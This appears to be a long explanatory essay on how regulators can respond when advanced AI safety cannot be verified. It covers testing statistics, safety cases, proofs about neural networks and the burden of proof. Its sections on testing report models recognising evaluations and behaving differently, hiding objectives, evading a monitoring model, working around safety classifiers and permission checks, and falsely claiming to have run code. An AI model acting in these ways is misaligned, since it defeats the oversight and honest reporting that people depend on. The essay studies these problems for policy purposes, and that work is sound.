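# Should regulators restrict advanced AI, or require simpler systems, when its safety cannot be verified?

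## What does it mean that an AI system cannot be verified, and what can a regulator do about it?

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors usually want evidence that a product is safe before anyone may use it. Developers of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cannot yet supply evidence as strong as an aviation authority would expect, but they release the models anyway. A regulator can allow use under conditions, require a simpler system that people understand better, refuse approval, or try to slow the technology's development. Which of these is sensible depends largely on the kind of system and on why the evidence is missing.

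### A bail score and a software agent

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge usually decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. Courts throughout Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties elsewhere, give the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment. It estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, lists nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearances. The developers chose them by analysing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, then checked the result on a second set of more than 500,000. The points for each factor are fixed and public. The Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment*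 (2016), the funder's account of the formula, rules out race, ethnicity and geography as factors. A defence lawyer can recalculate the score by hand, and the judge, who must weigh all the evidence, may depart from it.

Unlike a system with nine inputs, Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model from the American developer Anthropic, has no fixed list of inputs or possible outputs. It can work as an agent, which means that, given a goal, it writes and runs code, operates programs and looks things up without a person choosing each step. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes engineering work that runs for days, in which the model coordinates hundreds and sometimes more than a thousand subagents (further AI workers that each do part of the job). Anthropic also warns there that someone could misuse the model's knowledge of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in wide-reaching cyberattacks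 or in building bioweapons, so the company ships it with safeguards.

### What engineers mean by verification

People who build safety-critical systems had a vocabulary for this long before frontier AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely, with "rarely" defined by a number such as once in a million demands. Assurance is the whole process of justifying that belief. Engineers start by identifying hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. They use these to work out requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, then specify how it will behave, and then build it.

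Validation checks the requirements themselves, to establish whether a system that met all of them would be safe where people will use it. Verification comes afterwards and, in Bloomfield and Rushby's account, checks three things: that the specification matches the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything in the system that no requirement called for, such as the unused portion of a software library, is harmless.

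Unlike validation, verification in this sense can in principle be exact. For the bail score, verifying that a court has added up the points correctly takes a minute. Validating the score is much harder, because an arrest records what the police did and is only a rough stand-in for what the person did. APPR reports that later studies found the score predictive across racial and ethnic groups. That finding concerns how well the score predicts arrests, not whether arrests are the right thing to predict.

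Debates about AI policy need a broader meaning of verification, so from here on the word means showing, with evidence others can check, that a system has a stated property, such as a failure rate below a set limit.

Such evidence is usually presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what one might look like for a frontier model. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried. The evidence comes from capability tests and outside testers' reports. The scope specifies the model, its safeguards and who has access, and the case lapses once later improvements exceed a stated margin. The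 developer writes the document, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would hold up for a real model. They also concede that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work in general, though most practitioners think they do.

The engineers' procedure breaks down early when applied to a neural network. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule, and a reviewer can trace it back to the requirement that called for it. The developers of a neural network instead choose a structure, a large body of examples and a measure of success, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. The model imagined by Buhl and colleagues has a trillion of these numbers. None of them corresponds to a particular requirement,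 so there is no detailed specification to check the finished model against. Checking that any extras are harmless is even harder, because no part of the network can be traced to a requirement and so all of it counts as extra. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that strong assurance requires a level of understanding that is currently infeasible for such systems.

A model can be learned from data and still be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to see how it reaches each result, as the bail score is. The opposite is a black box, a model whose workings are either too complex for people to follow or secret. Complexity and secrecy are quite different defects, but the phrase "cannot be verified" covers both, along with a more ordinary one.

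### Why the evidence may be missing

An AI system is usually unverified because nobody has done the work yet. A county that adopts the bail score has its own defendants, police and courts, so the score's accuracy there is unknown until someone studies local records. That takes time and money, but it fixes the problem. Idaho came close to writing this remedy into law. *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced* (Idaho Legislature, 2019), the first draft of a bill on bail algorithms, would have barred the state from using any of them until someone had shown it to be free of bias against legally protected groups.

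For other systems, the required failure rate is too low for any feasible amount of testing to confirm. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that confirming an airliner's permitted rate of catastrophic failure by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by understanding their designs, which developers of neural networks mostly cannot do. A bigger testing budget does not help much, but better science would, as would using the system where less is at stake.

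Other systems cannot be verified because outsiders may not examine them, however much the owner knows about them. CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) describes how trade-secret law shielded algorithms that courts used in sentencing to predict reoffending, including faulty ones. Idaho ended up addressing this problem with a law that took effect in July 2019, which EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) records as the first state law of its kind. Under the statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, the public may inspect, audit and test everything the builder used to make or validate a bail tool, defendants may review the calculations behind their own scores, and builders may not claim trade secrecy to keep the material out of a court case. Legislators had dropped the ban on unproven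 tools from the text, so the law lets people examine a tool but does not require anyone to prove it fair beforehand.

Frontier AI has this problem as well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for machines working alongside people. Such a customer needs a safety case for the model to write one for the robot, and frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their models.

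A remedy for one obstacle to verification does not remove the others. Applying Idaho's statute to a frontier model would open a trillion numbers to public inspection, but the public would learn little from them. Outside experts could learn more from the training data and test results, and might catch a developer in a false claim, but they still could not confirm a very low failure rate.

### What a regulator can do

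The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are these.

| Response | What it restricts | Who acts | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with monitoring | Nothing at first, but the operator must record and report failures | The operator reports; the regulator can step in | A long enough record without serious failures |
| Approval with limits on use or human review | Where, by whom or how people may use the system, or whether its output takes effect without a person's decision | The regulator sets the limits; operators and reviewers apply them | Evidence that covers the wider use |
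| Required fallback | Running the system with no simpler system, older method or person ready to take over | The regulator sets the rule; the operator maintains the fallback | Evidence that the system is safe on its own |
| Replacement by a simpler system | Any use of the advanced system for that task | The regulator, or the public body that buys the system | Evidence, open to checking, that the advanced system is safe enough and clearly better |
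| Refusal or withdrawal | All use of that system | The licensing authority, or the developer under orders | Repair of the fault, or a new application with better evidence |
| Pause on development | Building or releasing any system above a set level | A legislature, several governments together, or developers by agreement | A condition stated in advance, such as an accepted demonstration of safety |

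Real cases do not fit neatly into these rows. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government placed both models under export controls after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls excluded only foreign nationals, so they were formally a limit on who could use the models, but they led to a withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

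Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department removed the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which by the company's own count blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers had also tested the safeguards. The government accepted a fix for one known weakness, but neither the fix nor the tests verified that the model was safe. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model resistant to every such technique.

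Aviation is a mature example of approval with monitoring. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the US Federal Aviation Administration orders a correction. In extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019–2020. The path back to service is fairly clear when there is a fault to find and fix. If nobody can locate a neural network's faults, however, the regulator has to settle for evidence that something else now catches them. The company's conduct sometimes matters as much as the machine. Cruise, a self-driving taxi firm, lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had already struck. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the company's poor initial response contributed to the harsh reaction.

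The word "fallback" in the table covers arrangements of very different strength. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request, most of Anthropic's applications send it to an older model instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology. This is a working fallback, and it makes sense as a response to misuse, because people can do less damage with a weaker model. But the older models are also large neural networks that nobody has verified. If the worry were that Fable's answers are unreliable, sending the question to Opus would replace one unverified system with another.

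### Restricting use and restricting development

A pause applies to systems that nobody has built yet, and so does pacing, a milder measure that slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The other responses apply to systems that already exist. For Buhl and colleagues, development includes designing, training and fine-tuning a system and adding its safeguards. Deployment means releasing it to a set of users or using it for real tasks.

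In practice, the line between the two is often unclear. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research before releasing it to customers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how they decide to do this than about their public releases. Buhl and colleagues' definition of deployment includes this internal use, but a regulator whose powers begin at the point of sale would have no authority over it.

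Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to treating the two stages separately. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only a small part of the evidence for their safety. On this view, a developer who builds the model first and looks for problems afterwards has skipped most of the safety work. They want the safety case to begin with development and to cover choices such as changing the training so that a model learns less that is useful for chemical or biological weapons. If they are right, a regulator who wants only to control use still has to examine how the developer built the system, which is a much smaller step than halting development.

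### Narrow and general-purpose systems

The bail score is a narrow system, built for one known task. A frontier model is general-purpose, and its users keep finding tasks that its developers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards for AI predate frontier models and address narrow systems. Such standards ask the developer to begin by stating the intended use. For a frontier model, that statement could be almost endless and still omit misuses.

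The available protections depend on whether the AI has a specific function. When it does, Bloomfield and Rushby rely mainly on fault tolerance, in which other parts of the system catch an error before it does damage. This requires a clear statement of what counts as an error. For general-purpose models, they rely more on resilience, which means recovering after a failure, but they accept that it does not directly help when the harm is irreversible.

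Arguments about one kind of system therefore often don't apply to the other. Using a points table instead of a complex model is a serious proposal for bail, where the task is to estimate a few likelihoods and one can test whether the table does so as well as the model. No points table can do a week of software engineering. The proposals since 2023 to pause frontier AI are based on harms that could spread far beyond whoever runs the model. The same demand would be odd for a bail score, which has an effect only while a court uses it. Human review is also more practical for a bail score, because a judge can read nine factors in a minute, while nobody can read everything that a thousand subagents do over several days.

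## Why can the safety of the most advanced systems not be demonstrated today?

More testing builds confidence in a machine, but only up to a limit that is easy to calculate.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails on some unknown fraction p of the occasions when people use it, and engineers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate that survives, called the 95% upper limit, is the solution of

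(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 support a rate below one in a thousand. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If one of the n trials fails, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/n.

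Bloomfield and Rushby grade assurance by the failure rate it can support. They call their allocation speculative because the right level depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they can do, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Level of assurance | Failure rate | Clean trials needed for a 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One in a thousand | 3,000 |
| Modest | One in a million | 3 million |
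| Strong, as for fatal accidents in aircraft | One in a billion | 3 billion |
| Exceptional, suggested for threats to human existence | One in a trillion | 3 trillion |

Airliner rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire operational life of all the aircraft of one type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, so the permitted rate is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a more lenient test than the 95% limit. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Even by this test, the aircraft would need a billion hours of testing, which gives the figure of 115,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need more than a century. The 95% limit would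 triple these figures.

### How aviation gets round the arithmetic

Aircraft makers have examined the design and construction in detail, so they have reason to believe that few or no faults are present. Bloomfield and Rushby express this belief as a probability. If engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never suffer a failure caused by a fault, however long the aircraft flies. Testing then only has to address the remaining doubt. Under a cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference, engineers who have observed n hours without failure can then justifiably expect another 10n.

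To begin service, the makers also need confidence only in the first year of flights, not in the aircraft's whole lifetime. In its first year a new type might fly 100,000 hours in total, because few copies exist. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and ten test rigs could complete them in six weeks. The first year's record then adds to the evidence for the second year, when more aircraft are flying. Early passengers face a somewhat higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this step-by-step method unless the initial confidence comes from something other than tests and accumulated experience.

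Developers of neural networks have no other source for this prior confidence. They can only hope that a network which does well on its training examples will do well on similar ones. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, notes from earlier work on reliability that no established theory explains how deep learning models generalise from what they have learned to new cases. Choosing the training data carefully gives developers only limited control. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, designers remove race from the data to prevent racial bias, but the network uses people's postcodes as a substitute. Without well-founded prior confidence, the multiplier disappears, and n failure-free hours once again justify expecting only n more.

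A language model can answer three million questions far sooner than an airliner can fly three million hours, so the number of trials should be less of an obstacle for AI developers than for aircraft makers. But the formula holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use, the person or program marking them recognises every failure, and future use resembles past use. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the usual ways of benchmarking AI systems do not meet the standard for statistically valid testing.

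### When the wording changes the score

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score depends on details that should not matter. They took 160 dangerous requests, ten from each of 16 categories, from the public collection AIR-Bench. They wrote each request in 20 ways, changing only the capitalization, punctuation or introductory phrase. Eleven language models produced 35,200 responses, and a twelfth, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each one was a proper refusal.

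A model's score can depend on how requests are worded, even when their meaning stays the same. For most of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 5 percentage points apart, equivalent to 8 changed verdicts on 160 requests. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 32 changed verdicts. Qwen2-7B, a small model, refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine when asked one way but gave an outline when asked another.

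These were small open models, far from the frontier, with 7 to 70 billion adjustable numbers. Some of the variation was probably chance, although in the typical case about a quarter of the paired comparisons between wordings showed a statistically significant difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a frontier model's score would move. But the explanation given by Stanovsky and colleagues also applies to frontier models. Engineers know how speed affects a crash, so they can expect a car that withstands one at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of what affects a language model's answer, so a good score on one set of questions does not guarantee a good score on another.

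The experiment also illustrates how easy it is to overcount evidence. Each model gave 3,200 responses. If these had all been independent and without a failure, they would have supported an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in a thousand. But 20 versions of one request are hardly independent. If each set of 20 counts as a single trial, there are only 160 trials, and even 160 without a failure would support an upper limit of only about 2%.

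Frontier developers test more thoroughly than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit in which other models probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. It also says the audit poorly covers very long tasks, groups of models working together, languages other than English, and tasks that a model cannot complete without breaking out of its test environment.

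In monitoring of real use inside the company, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. To show by testing alone that a behavior occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, a developer needs about 30,000 outputs from real work in which it never occurs, and invented scenarios do not count toward that number.

### A record that cannot distinguish two models

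*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a problem that better sampling would not solve. A model with a hidden objective could behave well whenever someone tests it, and its test results would then be the same as those of a model with no hidden objective. Evidence should change a person's mind only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another, and a clean record is certain under both. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective should still think so after a million clean tests.

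This argument is conclusive only if the concealment is perfect. A model that slipped once in a thousand tests would have a 95% chance of giving itself away within 3,000. Current models are also fairly poor at some kinds of concealment. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was told to complete a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a monitoring model. It succeeded 16–17% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning, and about 25% when the monitor could not. But hiding an objective from a tester is easier than hiding an act from a monitor, because a model that can recognise a test only has to do nothing wrong during it.

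Several governments now ask for evidence about such hidden properties. Seth and Sankarapu compare the access to a model that each law or framework seems to assume with the access that independent evaluators can routinely obtain, and call the difference the "audit gap". Access ranges from seeing a model's outputs, to reading the developer's documents, to examining the network itself, and evaluators mostly get only the outputs. All seven of the frameworks they examine most closely include claims that evaluators cannot check with the access they have. California's SB 53 has the largest gap, because of its claims about catastrophic risk. Singapore's AI Verify has the smallest, because it breaks much of its criteria into specific, testable claims.

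Seth and Sankarapu's full inventory has 21 entries, but they checked only four against the primary legal text, and deciding what access evaluators ought to have involves some judgement. The count therefore matters less than their distinction between what testing can and cannot show. They accept that testing can support limits on bias, robustness to specified changes, and narrow limits on what a model can do. It can also show that a model has a capability, since one success is enough. They deny that testing can show that a model has no hidden objective or is not deceiving its testers.

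### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell a test from real work, so a model with a hidden objective could act on it less often in testing than in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

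The strongest model in that comparison was Claude Opus 4.6. Several newer Claude models have since overtaken it, so today's leading models are probably at least as good. But the models in the comparison were asked directly about somebody else's record. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, and they did not measure whether noticing would change how it acts.

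*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found signs that models sometimes suspect a test without being prompted to. Among dangerous tasks where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, that reasoning suggested suspicion in 19% of cases when the model answered once, and in 6% when it steered a simulated robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested suspicion and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to this "simulated eval", but then went ahead with the task.

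Experiments that alter a model's internal state provide evidence that awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which researchers changed models' compliance with harmful requests by adjusting the internal signals associated with being tested. The paper distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measured.

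A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reported in June that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.1, its researchers used a tool that turns a network's internal activity at a given word into an English description. They applied it to a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, in which the model behaved well. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet the tool's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would treat an actual person.

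*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intended. The model said it was being tested so often that the organisation considered its results unusable.

### What mathematical proof can cover

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones no tester would think of, and it holds even if the model can recognise tests. Since 2020, researchers have held an annual competition for software that proves properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest one, which compared 13 tools, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

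Each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. In a typical problem, the tool starts with a picture that the network labels correctly and tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's values, layer by layer through to the output. If the bounds rule out a wrong label, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again, until it succeeds, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

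This is a much stronger result than any number of successful tests, but it applies only to the stated set of inputs. A proof about one photograph and slight variations of it does not cover a different photograph. Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. Many proof methods also assume exact numbers, while computers round them, so in borderline cases the network that runs may behave differently from the one in the proof. In earlier years, the competition's allowance for rounding meant that two tools could in principle give contradictory answers and both be marked correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but they say the underlying difficulty remains.

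Bloomfield and Rushby doubted in 2025 that such methods could yet handle something as large as the object detector in a self-driving car. Their more important objection is that a car needs to recognise pedestrians correctly, and a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow still passes the stability test. To prove correct recognition, someone would first have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. For a frontier model, the property to define might be "never gives meaningful help to someone building a weapon", which depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. Faster computers and better proof software will allow proofs about larger networks, but someone would still have to write that definition.

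### What researchers can see inside a model

Concealment would matter less if evaluators could read a model's internal state directly. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a network's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's workings did materially better than a team without access to its internals or training data.

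These results are impressive and show that internal evidence can reveal things that outputs don't. But they are still far from the failure rates in the table. A probe that misses between 1% and 5% of deceptive answers could miss many of them in a system that answers millions of questions, and a 1% false-alarm rate on a million honest answers would produce 10,000 false alarms. Researchers also need known examples of deception to train and check a probe, and a model that deceives in a way nobody has staged may not produce the same pattern.

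The tool that describes internal activity in English has similar strengths and limits. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 recommended a strategy for a computer game, reporting that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", but it had no means of running the game. The tool's description of the activity at those words was that the model "never actually ran it in the session", which anyone could confirm from the record. When the tool finds nothing suspicious, there is no such check, so there may be nothing to find or the tool may have missed it. Anthropic used the tool mostly on conversations that its monitors had already flagged. The company found no sign of significant misalignment, but it acknowledges that its assessments "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model".

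Advanced systems are hard to inspect partly because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Each neuron can therefore take part in several unrelated features, which leaves no clear list of parts to check. Independent evaluators also rarely get the internal data that probes need. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a developer's evidence would include a probe, an experiment that disables the relevant components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside evaluator would reproduce all of this in a secure computing environment. They think the probes and smaller disabling experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure remains an aspiration for models above about 400 billion. They also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce good probe results.

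### Has any technology ever been proved safe?

Regulators approve airliners on the basis of a probability, without proof that they are safe. Seth and Sankarapu argue that aircraft and medical devices differ from AI because they have comparatively well-understood ways of failing, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Medicines are harder to distinguish from AI, because doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, relying on trials which show that they do. But a trial can draw its patients from the population that will take the drug, and the drug's chemistry is the same inside the trial as outside it. A frontier model's uses keep changing, and it may behave differently when it is being tested.

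The objection to requiring absolute proof is sound, because a regulator needs to know what failure rate the evidence can support and whether that rate is good enough for the proposed use. Suppose an office wants a model to sort incoming letters and can tolerate one mistake in a thousand. If staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen letters and found no mistakes, they would have reasonable grounds to use the model, at least until the model or the kind of letters changed. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that valid testing could be adequate for some specific uses of AI where failure does not threaten life. For more dangerous uses, they prefer to surround the AI with simpler systems that engineers can verify.

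The number of uses matters as much as the failure rate. A model that fails once in a million requests will fail 100 times a day if it answers 100 million requests a day. That may be acceptable when the failure is a wrong restaurant address, but not when it is instructions that help someone make a weapon. Barrett and colleagues say that moving from everyday reliability to aviation's requires a "massive increase" in rigour and evidence. They also warn that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even when no person understands the system well enough to vouch for them, so extensive documentation is not evidence that a system has reached aviation's level of reliability.

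The most important safety claim, that a frontier model will not contribute to mass deaths, is also the hardest to support. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues rested on the model being too weak to cause such an event. Tests can support that argument quite well while models fail at easy versions of the task. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it believes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For known weapons, the developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards will hold and that the model will behave well, and the evidence for this is much weaker. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity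 tests, but neither term is a failure rate that an outsider could check.

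## Who should have to prove what, and how strong must the proof be?

The burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence about an AI system is inconclusive, as it is for frontier models, because the side with the burden then loses. If the regulator has the burden, a developer may go ahead until someone shows that the system is dangerous, whereas a developer with the burden must first show that the system is safe enough. The standard of proof, meaning how much evidence counts as enough, is a separate matter, so a law could put the whole burden on developers and still require almost no evidence from them.

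### The case for putting the burden on developers

One way to test a model's safety is to have outside evaluators search for dangerous behaviour and treat the model as safe if they find none. This rewards poor testing, because evaluators who look less carefully find less. It also gives the developer a reason to tell the evaluators as little as possible.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that anyone developing or deploying AI that could harm whole societies should have to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below acceptable limits. The regulator would choose the risks and set a limit for each. The paper gives illustrative limits of 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI systems.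 The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where a US reactor design must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

Developers are best placed to produce the evidence. They chose the training data, they can run the model without its safeguards, and they have far more money than the evaluators. They also profit from a release, while people who never used the product may share in the harm. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, took a similar view, holding that those who put AI systems into the world should have to prove that the systems are trustworthy and perform as claimed. The second requirement is easier to meet because developers can limit what they claim.

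Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with evidence about the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One test they suggest is of the developer's inspection tools. The developer's staff might receive 100 models, an unknown number of which will ignore instructions whenever they infer that nobody is watching. All the models give identical outputs on the inputs chosen for the test, so the staff have to find the deceptive ones from their internals alone. A developer can clearly fail this test, which isn't true of a written assurance. Testers would repeat it in different settings and with other dangerous properties.

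The sample limits don't specify what they apply to, as a real rule would need to. A limit of 1 in 100,000 could be per year, per model or per company. If it applied to each model each year, twenty models at the limit would together carry a risk of about 1 in 500 over ten years.

The burden of proof also has to apply before release, because companies use new models internally first. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that merely storing a powerful model exposes it to theft. It wants earlier tests for dangerous capabilities and better forecasts of them before training begins.

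### When a demand for proof amounts to a ban

Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that demanded proof would ban frontier models. Some proposals come close to demanding it. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which Gans (2024) quotes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, called for shared protocols to ensure that advanced systems are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts can apply that standard because they judge a particular past event. Nobody has yet described evidence that would meet it for a frontier model.

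Critics expect a law requiring proof of safety to go wrong however officials apply it. If officials apply it literally, it becomes a ban that legislators may never have openly debated, and these critics think anyone who wants a ban should argue for one directly. If officials apply it less strictly, developers may submit thousands of pages that only a large company can afford to write, or prove something narrow and easy, such as that a model never uses a particular slur.

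That is a good objection to a demand for literal proof, but Wasil and colleagues ask developers only to show that the risk is below a stated limit. Whether developers can do that depends on the limit. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can release a model 300,000 times to see whether it leads to a biological attack. The estimate would have to come from indirect evidence and expert judgement. For the most serious risks, a numerical limit may therefore be nearly as hard to satisfy as a demand for proof.

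A more workable rule would state in advance what evidence each use requires, and require more as the possible harm grows. As a starting point, suppose a system brings a benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it is not, and the chance that it is harmful is p. Deploying it is worthwhile on average if (1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently if p < B/(B + H). If the harm would be 9 times the benefit, the developer has to show that p is below 10%. A limit of 1 in 100,000 suits a system whose possible harm is about 100,000 times its benefit. People willing to give up some expected benefit to avoid a catastrophe would set the limit lower.

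The kind of evidence should change too. For the bail score, a court could reasonably ask for a study of local records. For a frontier model that writes software, a customer might want a record of its performance in real work and an outside review of the safeguards. If the model could also help someone make a weapon, or might have a hidden objective, good test results are not enough, and the developer would need evidence from the model's internals and training. Often that evidence does not exist yet, so for the most dangerous uses this rule has the same effect as a ban today. Unlike a ban, though, it specifies what evidence would allow those uses, and it leaves less dangerous ones alone.

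### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers debated how to act on incomplete evidence long before frontier AI. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an intergovernmental agreement, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective protection. This removes an excuse for inaction, but it does not specify what to do or who must prove what.

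Stronger forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up the Wingspread Statement, which takes this position and supports precautions even when the link between cause and effect is not fully established. The strongest form forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents show that it won't.

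The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), has few objections to the weak form but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including inaction. Releasing a frontier model might cause a disaster, but withholding it might also lead to deaths if it would have helped researchers find a treatment or repair a dangerous flaw in hospital software. Nobody can prove that either choice is harmless, so a regulator who applies the principle to both must reject both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people apply it to the risks they happen to notice.

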